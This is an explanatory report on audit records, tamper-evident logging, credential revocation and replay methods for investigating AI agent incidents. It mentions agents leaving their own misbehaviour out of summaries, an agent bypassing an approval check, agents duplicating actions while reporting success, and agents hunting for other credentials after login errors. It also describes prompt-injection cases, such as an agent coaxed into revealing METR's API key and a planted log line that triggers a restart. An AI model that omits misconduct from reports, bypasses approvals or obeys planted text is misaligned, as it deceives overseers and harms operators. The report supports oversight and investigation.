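Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, say that existing logs often capture isolated events without linking them to what the user wanted, who delegated the work or which permissions were in force. The harness's debugging log may fill some of these gaps. But Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, find that agent traces also have gaps, often omitting retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.

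A debugging log is also weak evidence in a dispute. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) points out that such logs don't establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing. An audit record has to do better on all three, because its purpose is to let a third party check the action later.

### Five conditions for an audit

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on an action only if the system meets five conditions.

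| Condition | Auditor's question | How the shop's record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a restart but not which service the agent restarted |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits the refused request a minute earlier |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It omits the checks that the control plane made |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the agent but not the alert or the engineer |
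| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator could have edited it without leaving a trace |

A system can meet four of these and fail the fifth. For example, a log might describe every successful action in detail but omit attempts a guard blocked. An auditor then could not tell an ordinary restart from one in which the agent had found a way around a refusal.

The third condition matters when an auditor checks a rule against a record. The result can be "complied", "violated" or "undecidable", and Nian and colleagues prove that it is always "undecidable" if the rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries has. Suppose the shop requires an engineer's approval for any restart while the log store is down. If its log format has no approval field, even a million entries won't show whether anyone followed the rule, however carefully the auditor searches them.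 The shop should therefore list its rules first and then choose the fields that each rule needs.

An empty field can be just as unhelpful, because a blank approval might mean that nobody had to approve the action, that nobody did, or that the recorder missed the approval. Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest explicitly marking where each phase of a run begins and ends. The shop can avoid some of the ambiguity by writing "not required" or "refused" instead of leaving the field blank.

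Their evidence that current systems fall short is indirect. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. But the scan did not test whether anyone could reconstruct a run. Several of the projects are research software, so they may not resemble the agents companies use in production.

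There is better evidence that recording adds little delay. A program called Aegis checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. At that rate, an incident with 300 tool calls would take about 2.5 seconds longer, which hardly matters in an outage. False alarms could matter more, because Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, a rate that would interrupt the same incident three or four times.

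### One complete record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that gives each record eight fields, covering an action from the model's request to its result. The invented restart could produce the following record.

| Field | Contents of the invented record |
|---|---|
| 1. Intent | At 02:14:05 the model requested the restart tool for "checkout" |
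| 2. Policy evaluation | Checkout restart policy, version 7. Passed: alert open and monitoring data current; no other change in progress; no restart in the past hour; dry run changes only the timestamp. Unconfirmed: checkout is failing. Verdict: escalate |
| 3. Human approval | Required. The engineer on call saw "Restart all six copies of checkout, one at a time. The log store is down, so the cause is unconfirmed." Approved at 02:16:40, with a signature that covers only this plan |
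| 4. Execution | At 02:16:45 the proxy sent Kubernetes one request to set checkout's restart timestamp, under credential handle 5518 |
| 5. Effects | Kubernetes accepted the request. Six new copies were ready at 02:19:10. No errors |
| 6. Context provenance | Alert 9041 and its hash; checkout's settings, with secrets removed, and their hash; a failed query to the log store. Environment: production |
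| 7. Code provenance | Hashes of the harness, the restart tool and the runbook |
| 8. Delegation provenance | The monitoring service started the run through alert 9041. Authority: the 12 checkout permissions, until the run ends |

The log records intent and execution separately because a tool may not run exactly what the model requested. The effects field holds what Kubernetes returned rather than the agent's account of the result. This is sensible because agents in several experiments left their own misbehaviour out of their summaries.

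A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. An investigator can use the hashes in the sixth field to check whether a saved copy of the alert matches the one the agent read. If the alert contains a planted instruction, the investigator can also search for every other action that lists the same hash.

The eight fields have no obvious place for the model's name and version. The shop should add both, because a new model can behave differently even if the harness, tools and runbook stay the same. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, includes an optional field for the model.

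The format also specifies when to write a record. A record that includes an action's effects can't be complete until the action has finished, so if the recorder crashes halfway through a restart, there may be no record of the restart. For high-risk systems, Sharif therefore requires two records of any action that changes something outside the agent. The first gives the decision before the action starts, and the second gives the outcome. The first is also better evidence that a check took place, because an entry written only afterwards could describe a check that nobody made.

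### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone who wants to hide a mistake could edit or delete the record of it. The Flight Recorder can't prevent this, but it combines three techniques to make such changes detectable. All three work because changing even one character of a record gives it a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash.

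The first technique is a hash chain:

1. The recorder converts each record to a standard sequence of bytes, so that the same record always has the same hash.
2. It copies the hash of each record into the next one. Record 58 therefore contains the hash of record 57.
3. If someone later changes record 57, its new hash doesn't match the copy in record 58.

A hash chain has two weak points. Someone can change the last record unnoticed, because no later record contains its hash. An intruder who controls the whole log can also change record 57 and recompute every later hash, which produces a false history with no inconsistencies.

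The second technique, a Merkle tree, summarizes a batch of records in one hash. For a batch of four, it works like this:

1. The recorder hashes each record, giving *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, giving *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄.
3. It joins those two and hashes them again. The result is the Merkle root.

To prove that the third record belongs to the batch, the shop gives an auditor the record along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The auditor works out *h*₃, then *h*₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the root the recorder saved. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records. In a batch of 100, the proof needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

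The recorder also links each batch to the one before it:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

Here *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone removes a whole batch, the next recorded value no longer matches the one recomputed from the remaining batches.

The third technique, anchoring, puts *R*ₜ where the company can't change it. The Flight Recorder publishes it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. Each entry holds the 32-byte value and a pointer to the previous entry, but none of the log's contents. An intruder can still recompute the company's whole log, but the new values won't match the published ones.

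Most companies won't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain is enough for internal audits if the company keeps it in storage that can't be overwritten. Two companies can also agree to trust a timestamping service. A blockchain is most useful when companies have a dispute without having agreed whose records to trust. The invented shop might want one for disputes with its payment provider, but it would have little use for one when reviewing its own restarts.

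### Test results and costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions and measured how often their verifier noticed.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
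| Presenting a second, consistent history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As expected, the hash chain alone did not detect when the last record was edited or deleted. Only anchoring exposed the second history, the kind an intruder would create by recomputing the hashes. There were no false alarms. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so they mainly show that the program works as designed.

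Structured fields also made the log easier to search. A text search of a plain log for the policy check on a harmful action returned 79 entries, one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct entry. A search of the plain log for delegations likewise returned 13 entries, one of them correct.

Writing a full record took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log entry. The last record in each batch can take much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to build and sign the blockchain entry.

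Nearly all of these results come from synthetic workloads. A program generated the agents' actions, and the researchers planted the failures and chose the questions. They checked the recorder's write speed on five real coding sessions, but those contained only 38 events, with no approvals or delegations. They compared the recorder with plain logging, not with a commercial audit system. It is still unclear whether investigators would find the recorder as useful in a real outage.

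The costs are low enough that this uncertainty shouldn't stop a company from trying it. Consider a company whose agents record 30,000 events a day. At 512 bytes each, they take up

30,000 × 512 bytes ≈ 15 MB a day.

With batches of 100, anchoring costs an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain. That comes to

0.3 × $2.30 = $0.69 a day.

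Anchoring the same batches on Ethereum itself would cost about $2,070 a day. These estimates assume particular network fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, so they will change. The storage figure is based on small synthetic events. If the company keeps an average of 20 KB of tool output per event, it will need another 600 MB of storage a day.

### What the log can't prove

Tamper evidence protects the records that exist, but it can't show that the recorder captured every event. If the agent bypasses the recorder, as Microsoft's agent bypassed an approval check, the log will be consistent but incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can detect an event missing from within a batch from the log alone.

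The ordinary Kubernetes log is valuable because the agent doesn't write it. The shop can check every change in that log against the audit records. A change without a matching record means the agent bypassed the recorder or someone else used its account. Kühlewind and Birkholz base their whole design on this kind of comparison, with the user, the agent and each service recording their own part. They concede that it fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

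Matching can't reveal an action that no service logged, such as the agent reading a file on its own machine. Similarly, the audit layer that Du and Chen propose can clear an agent of blame only if all the influence between agents passed through the recorded channel. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the recorder on hardware that can sign a statement of which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the company had not switched off or altered the recorder.

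The log also can't establish that entries written after a break-in are true, because an intruder who controls the recorder can write false records with valid hashes. Anchoring protects only the batches published before the break-in, so larger batches leave records unprotected for longer. At a steady 30,000 events a day, a batch of 100 fills in just under five minutes. But the invented shop's agent might make 250 tool calls one night and none for the next week, which would leave the last 50 records without an anchor all that time. The shop should close the batch at the end of each run, however few records it contains.

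For the same reason, the agent shouldn't write its own audit records. Sharif allows agents with little or no verified identity to do so, but otherwise recommends a separate component with its own signing key. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another proposed design, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, and the agent has no access to the key. The invented shop could have the control plane and the proxy write the records, since they already receive each request and run outside the agent's virtual machine.

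### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they choose an action. Google requires its operations agents to log this text. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want the log to include the signals the agent used, the hypotheses it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and how confident it was. Engineers can read the reasoning during an incident and comment on each step. Google also uses the stored runs to find and fix faults in the agent.

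Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the Flight Recorder to store the action that the model proposed, but not the reasoning behind it. They argue that reasoning text varies between suppliers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it.

An agent's recorded reasoning may also be inaccurate. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that includes reasoning, but warns that the visible text might differ from the reasoning that produced the action. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that visible reasoning is becoming less informative.

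Google's rule makes sense for debugging, where even an imperfect explanation can point an engineer to the right log file. The case for leaving reasoning out is stronger for an audit, because an auditor can check which alert the agent read and which request it sent, but can't check whether the recorded reasoning describes why the model sent it. A company can serve both purposes by keeping the reasoning in a separate debugging store, with fewer readers and an early deletion date, and linking it to the audit record by number. It should treat that text as a lead to follow up, like the "confession" after the PocketOS deletion.

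### Keeping secrets out of the log

A detailed log is an attractive target because one break-in could reveal everything the agents have read. In the invented shop, that includes checkout's database password if the recorder saves the output of step 2.

It is safest to remove a secret before the recorder writes anything, because deleting it later changes the record's hash and breaks the chain. Sharif handles later deletions with "tombstones", which replace a deleted record but keep its original hash so that a verifier accepts the break. A tombstone could also hide evidence, so the organization would have to control who can create one.

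Filters miss some secrets, so the shop should encrypt what remains. The Flight Recorder keeps the full details of each event in encrypted form, apart from the hash chain, and gives each event its own key. It derives a batch key from a master secret, and then derives the event keys from the batch key:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(master secret, batch *t*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, event *i*).

HKDF is a standard key-derivation function that is impractical to reverse. An auditor investigating three events receives three keys and can't read anything else. But someone who obtains the batch key, perhaps through a court order, can decrypt the whole batch. Destroying one event's key also doesn't erase the event, because anyone with the batch key can derive that key again.

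Another option is Sharif's, which bans raw inputs and outputs from audit records and stores hashes instead. This works well for long, unpredictable data, but a reader can recover guessable data by hashing each guess and comparing it with the stored hash.

One optional field in Sharif's format, a hash of the full content before redaction, could make this worse. An intruder who has the configuration with only the password redacted could try likely passwords until the hash matches. This would reveal a guessable password like "checkout2026", but not a long random one. The shop should leave that field out or compute the hash after redaction.

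The record still has to show which credential the agent used. Sharif has an optional field for the type, such as "bearer token", but that isn't enough to find one token among thousands. The invented record gives the proxy's handle number, 5518, which is useless to a thief. An investigator can look it up in the proxy's log, find the Kubernetes token the proxy used, and revoke that token if it is still valid.

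### Proposals for a common format

If the shop's agent passes work to another company's agent, the two logs have to be compatible. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several proposals for a common format on its website. All are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and none is a standard. A draft expires after six months unless someone renews it, and the IETF warns against citing one as anything but work in progress. According to slides for an IETF meeting early in the year, no IETF standard existed for agent records that can be verified across vendors.

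The three most detailed drafts cover different things.

| Draft | What it records | Tool inputs and outputs | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission, across several companies | Preferably a hash, with the content elsewhere | Possible where the model exposes it |
| Sharif | One agent's session, in strict order | Hashes only | Optional hash |
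| Birkholz and colleagues | A whole conversation, with its tool calls | Full content | Full text where available |

Birkholz and colleagues' format would give an investigator the most information, but any password in the tool output would end up in the record unless a filter removed it first. With Sharif's format, an investigator could confirm that a saved copy of the configuration was the one the agent read, but could learn nothing from the record if nobody had saved a copy.

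Sharif's draft has the most practical detail on refusals. When a guard blocks an action, the record can include a standard code for the reason, such as a missing permission or a revoked agent. In the invented shop, the refused attempt on the payment service would carry the code for a missing permission. The last record of a session should also state how many records the session contains, which makes it harder to delete the final records unnoticed.

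The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz is the best suited to permissions that change during a run. It has separate record types for grants, approvals, narrowings, withdrawals and expiries. An auditor who reads these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. For example, if an engineer gives the checkout agent temporary permission to roll back payments, the auditor can tell whether the rollback happened before or after that permission expired. A shared number links all the records of a run, even across companies, but outsiders may also be able to learn from it how large the run was and who took part.

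A fourth proposal, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), was due to expire in October. With so many formats still changing, the shop would do better to choose the fields it needs to answer its own questions and convert them later than to wait for a standard.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Birkholz and colleagues summarize the main duties. The logs must help people identify situations that could create a risk and monitor the system's operation. Providers must keep the logs for at least six months and give them to the authorities on a reasoned request. Some biometric systems must also log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The Act doesn't require hash chains or any other particular form of tamper evidence.

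These duties don't apply yet. Sharif gives August 2026 as the starting date, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, reports the change.

An agent that restarts an online shop's checkout probably won't count as high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, so an agent that keeps a power grid's control systems running is more likely to count.

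The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, may affect the shop sooner. It applies to systems that handle card data. Birkholz and colleagues report that it requires companies to keep audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. If checkout handles card data, the shop should plan to keep the agent's records for at least a year.

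## Investigating an incident by revoking, reconstructing and replaying

Suppose an engineer at the invented shop notices checkout's database password in a summary that the agent posted to the incident channel the night before. Nobody knows yet whether anyone has used it. The shop could respond in this order:

1. Stop the agent, its sub-agents and the alerts that start it.
2. Revoke the password, along with any credential someone could have obtained by using it.
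3. Preserve the logs and the agent's virtual machine.
4. Find the other copies of the password and work out who could read them.
5. Reconstruct the run from the records.
6. Replay part of the run to test possible explanations.

Revocation comes before the investigation because a thief can do a lot of damage while the team is still reading logs. In *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, Maruccia describes three developers in Mexico who normally paid about $180 a month for Google's AI services. In February 2026 someone apparently got hold of their key, and the bill reached about $82,000 in two days, or roughly $1,700 an hour.

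Some clean-up steps destroy evidence. Checkout has to restart to pick up the new password, which erases any data stored only inside the old copies of the program. One engineer can save that data while another prepares the new password. The shop should suspend the agent's account rather than delete it, and copy the virtual machine's disk before wiping it.

Investigators search for copies of the password in the trace log, the agent's memory and anywhere else its context may have been sent. Typing the password into a log search can leave another copy in the search history, which is another reason to change it first.

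To reconstruct the run, the shop combines records from separate systems into one timeline. The harness's record shows when the agent read the password, and the database's log lists the logins since then. A login from an address that checkout never uses would be strong evidence of theft. Finding no strange logins is reassuring only if the database records successful logins, which some databases don't do by default.

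### What survives a revocation

Revoking one token may leave others working. A thief whose access token stops working can use a refresh token to get a new one. The standard for revoking both kinds is *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). A server asked to revoke a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens that came from the same grant, if it can. But if the request names only the access token, the server may leave the refresh token active.

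Services differ in what they cancel when a token is revoked. According to Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint*, its server cancels all of an application's tokens for a user, whichever one is in the request. The email service Resend can't cancel an access token separately. Its *Revoke Token* tells developers to revoke the refresh token instead, which ends the whole grant. Resend's server also returns the same success code every time, so the reply doesn't confirm that anything has changed. The shop should try the old tokens afterwards to check that they no longer work.

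If a thief uses a stolen key to assume a cloud role, the role's temporary keys can keep working until they expire, even after the shop cancels the stolen key. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can block all sessions of that role that began before a chosen time. This also cuts off the shop's own programs that use the role until they fetch new keys. Databases commonly check a password only when a connection opens, so the shop has to close existing connections as well as change the password.

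Revoking a token also works only if the service checks for revocation, and some services check only the token's signature and expiry date. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse single-use approval tokens on a simulated service. The service accepted both attempts when it checked only signatures, and rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

Restoring an old backup can make even a correct list out of date. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report in which single-use tokens reappeared after a restore of Vault, a widely used secrets store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that restoring an agent can bring back a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include any way to roll an agent back, so researchers have barely studied this problem.

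### The theft of METR's API key

An intruder can also leave behind a new credential of their own, which won't appear on any list of tokens derived from the stolen one. This happened to METR, which tests advanced AI models and has published an account of the theft (METR, 2026).

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held an API key for METR's account with a model developer. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But an AI had written the application from the researcher's descriptions ("vibe coding"), and the code had a fail-open flaw, which lets everyone in when a security check fails. The login silently stopped working, and for several days anyone could use the server.

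METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of newly registered websites for names connected with language models or agents. Getting the API key then took very little skill, because the attacker simply asked an agent on the server to reveal it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to return later, and spent three weeks using the API key to run publicly available models. The credits would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given them to METR for free.

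Several things hid the theft. METR's evaluations use a lot of model time, so staff were used to heavy traffic and to odd errors about usage limits. Not every user of its dashboard could see the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding those limits. Because the credits were free, there was no bill to notice and no budget to run out, and METR had no way to put a spending limit on the key.

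Once METR realized that the extra usage didn't come from an evaluation, it traced the usage to the researcher's server. It immediately revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also alerted the model developer. METR then searched for further damage, partly with agents, and its security consultant, Calif, made a separate assessment. They found that the attacker had taken only the one key.

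Replacing only the API key would have been a poor response because the attacker could have used the SSH key to log in and steal the replacement.

METR has since clarified and expanded its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines, and it now reviews the security of applications that researchers make public. It has also expanded its monitoring, removed some useless alerts and added spending alerts to keys where possible. A credential broker would have kept the key away from the agent, but while the login was broken, the attacker could still have run up costs by giving the agent work. Spending alerts would help whether an attacker took the key or used the agent.

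A second incident shows the risk of restoring a service before anyone understands what was wrong with it. In May, METR learned that attackers were probing its systems and switched off nearly all its public services. A few days later it switched one back on without noticing a bug that could expose unpublished data, and learned of the bug only when an independent researcher reported it. The attackers had not returned to that service.

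### Four kinds of replay

The records usually show what an agent did, but the organization may also want to know why the agent did it and whether a fix would prevent it from happening again. Engineers use the word "replay" for four methods of answering these questions.

| Kind of replay | What runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record back | Nothing | What did the agent read, request and change? |
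| Re-executing with stored outputs | The harness and other ordinary software, with stored results in place of the model and tools | Would this software, or a corrected version, handle the same run in the same way? |
| Re-running the model from a chosen step | The model, with simulated tools | Would the agent have been likely to act differently if one thing had changed? |
| Repeating the task live | Everything | What does the agent do with this task now? |

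Reading back the record is the safest method and often the only one needed. If the record shows that the agent quoted a password in its summary, the team doesn't need an experiment to decide that the password has to change.

Repeating the task live is the easiest option to set up, but usually the least informative about what happened. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, points out that a difference in a live rerun may come from the agent or from data that has changed since the original run. By the next afternoon, the shop's traffic and logs will be different, and the faulty release may be gone.

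Replaying an incident on live systems can also repeat the damage; in the shop, another restart could interrupt payments. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) examined how often agents repeat an action by mistake, using 25,930 simulated runs of tasks such as charging customers and starting deployments. Li told the agents to do everything exactly once, then made some requests fail in ambiguous ways.

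When a service had done the work but its reply got lost, leading models usually looked up what had happened, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they found nothing, tried again and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%. In 90% of all the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

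If a request times out and the service shows no result, the request may be lost or may arrive ten minutes later, and the agent can't tell which, however carefully it checks. For the same reason, an agent's last request may still take effect after the agent is stopped.

The usual way to prevent duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. In Li's tests, offering these keys for every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. The keys help less when someone restores an agent from a saved point, because the agent may create a new key for the same action. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to just before an irreversible action in ten trials, and the simulated service carried out the action twice in all ten. None of the ten runs without a restore produced a duplicate.

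### Why hosted models don't repeat exactly

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. It scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model picks the highest-scoring token, so identical input should produce identical output, but on a hosted service it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits,

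(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010.

A hosted service processes requests from many customers together in batches. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the token scores. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one may score higher, and all the text after it can then differ. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identifies varying server load as the main reason for the inconsistency. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the customer can't choose the batch.

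Engineers can prevent this with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines got identical output from an open model in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that vLLM, another such program, offers the same method. A company that runs its own model can therefore reproduce outputs exactly if it accepts lower speed, while a customer of a hosted model depends on what the supplier offers.

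Setting the temperature has no effect on some hosted models, including the OpenAI and DeepSeek reasoning models that *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested.

The difference between hosted and local models also appears in experiments. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports that setting the temperature to zero eliminated variation in three of four local models but not in a hosted one. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) repeated identical requests with the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The hosted model reproduced none of four answers, while a model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer.

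Small variations can change the result of a run. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failed runs by teams of agents and repeated them at temperature zero. A complete rerun produced the same failure 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded results up to a chosen step and running only the rest live raised that rate to 81%.

A rerun can also reach the same result through different steps. Khatchadourian compared 2,957 runs of agents on two kinds of invented financial tasks. On data problems, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three of its runs in 84% of cases, but it called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case with a negative share price, it decided to quarantine the record every time but tried to alert a person only once. These are older models, and the Claude models ran at their default temperature, so the rates matter less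 than the gap between the two. If the shop reruns an incident and the agent restarts checkout again, the shop should check whether the agent read the same evidence before restarting it.

### Re-executing with stored outputs

The shop can avoid the model's variability by replaying an incident without calling the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a program that records every call to the model or a tool. In a full replay, each call returns its stored output, so the run repeats exactly. In a "cut-point" replay, the engineer chooses some calls to run live with new code, and the others return their stored outputs.

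In one of their examples, an agent was asked to make a trade of about $1,000, read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares worth roughly $190,000. An engineer can add a limit to the trading tool and then resend the agent's request to sell 1,000 shares. The limit should block it, and the engineer can check this without needing a model to repeat the mistake.

Chawla and Koul tested this on six recorded incidents. Each time, the test failed the faulty tool and passed both the corrected tool and a version with harmless edits. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, and the tests detected 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 didn't affect the decision on the recorded input and 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. A test that also used a stored output for the tool itself detected none of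 the changes, because the new code never ran.

The incidents were small, the models were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, repairs and tests themselves. Each recording also covers only one input, so a limit that blocks a recorded sale of 1,000 shares may still allow a sale of 900. Chawla and Koul recommend running a destructive tool in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whenever the replay calls it live.

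Anything that runs live may depend on conditions missing from the record, such as the time of day or the next random number. Liu and Lu (2026) measured this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, using 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the agents' recorded code without calling a model, twice under each of two set-ups, making 284 attempts.

| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Random numbers also reset before each step |
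|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict only | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Resetting the random numbers made 26 more runs match under the strict comparison but only four more when Liu and Lu ignored the printed output. Most mismatches were differences in the text of login tokens. Every run with at most one login matched under both set-ups. Of the 30 runs with repeated logins, one matched under the declared settings and 27 with the resets.

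The tokens still matter. In one run, both set-ups matched the original on all three checks, but Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried to use an earlier token. With the resets, all the logins had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled the earlier one too. Under the declared settings, the tokens differed and the earlier one still worked. Someone using these replays to find out whether a logout had shut out a thief would get opposite answers from the two set-ups. This was a single case in an old version of AppWorld, but it is a good reason to check revocation on the real service.

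Comparing replays only with one another can hide such problems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restored each one five times. The five copies from each point always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run at nine points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position in the random number sequence, and adding it removed every difference. The shop should therefore compare its first replay with the original run before it changes anything.

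### Re-running the model from a chosen step

Stored outputs can't show what the model would have done with different information, so the shop has to run the model again to find out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, makes one change and runs the agent from there many times. The change can be a fresh choice by the model, a particular action, a different tool result, an edited history or a different model. The program then estimates how much the change affected the chance of a bad outcome.

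The step that mattered is hard to find because rerunning the model from step 2 also lets it choose again at steps 3, 4 and 5. Those later choices can change the outcome and make an irrelevant early step seem important. Shah looks for the last step at which a fresh choice still clearly changes the outcome. In one example, a customer-support agent reads a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and then issues it. Issuing the refund only carries out the earlier decision, so the program identifies the decision as the cause.

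Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time on a fresh attempt. If the program keeps both recorded mistakes, the run always fails. If it keeps one and retries the other, the run fails 30% of the time, and if it retries both, 9% of the time. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over every order in which the mistakes could be added. For A, this gives

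½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

B gets the same share, and together they account for the whole difference of 0.91. In a test with this total, Shah's program assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to a third, irrelevant step.

Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers. The method also excludes tools with real side effects, so the shop would have to simulate every tool that can change something.

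Luan and colleagues found that rerunning failed tasks up to three times repaired 6.9% of them, so a useless change can look like a repair by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo, which is the agent's original action. They restore the environment to the chosen step, check that every recorded tool result is reproduced byte for byte, and run the replacement action and the original action five times each from that step. They then subtract the original action's success rate from the replacement's. On 62 failures in a simulated back office, replacement actions from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

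### Testing a line in the invented checkout log

Suppose that on another night the shop's agent restarts checkout although the payment service is at fault, and the restart interrupts customers who are paying. An engineer reads the record and finds the line "checkout has failed and needs a restart" in checkout's log. A customer had typed it into the delivery-notes field. The control plane allows a restart only if recent logs show that checkout is failing, so the shop needs to test separately whether the line influenced the model to request the restart and whether it caused the control plane to allow it.

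To replay the model's part, the shop sets up the harness on a machine with no connection to production. The credentials from the incident stay revoked, and placeholders replace them. The harness gets a new API key for the model, with a spending limit. Tool calls return stored results, and the restart tool only records that the agent called it. If the agent makes a call that has no stored result, the run stops and the shop counts that run separately.

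Connecting the real tools during a replay and relying on the revoked credentials to make them harmless would be simpler, but every call would return a login error that the agent did not see during the incident. Agents often respond to such errors by looking for another credential.

The shop starts each run just before the agent reads the log. In half of the runs the log is unchanged. In the other half, an ordinary delivery note of the same length replaces the suspicious line. Suppose the results are as follows:

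| Log | Runs | Agent requested a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| Line replaced | 50 | 9 (18%) |

The difference is 64 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49 to 79, so the line almost certainly makes this agent more likely to restart checkout. One run with the line and one without would have been very weak evidence. Even if the line had no effect and the agent restarted checkout half the time, a quarter of such pairs would show a restart only in the run with the line.

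The test can't establish that the line caused the restart on that particular night, because the agent sometimes restarts checkout without it. If the line never discourages a restart, the share of restarts that depended on it is

(0.82 − 0.18) / 0.82 ≈ 78%.

That makes the line the likely cause of the original restart. The estimate also assumes that the supplier hasn't changed the model since then, and that removing the password from the stored configuration didn't affect the agent's choice. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since 50 runs of each kind could easily miss an effect of 10 percentage points. The test also can't show what the customer intended, because someone who innocently copied an error message into the form would have had the same effect as an attacker.

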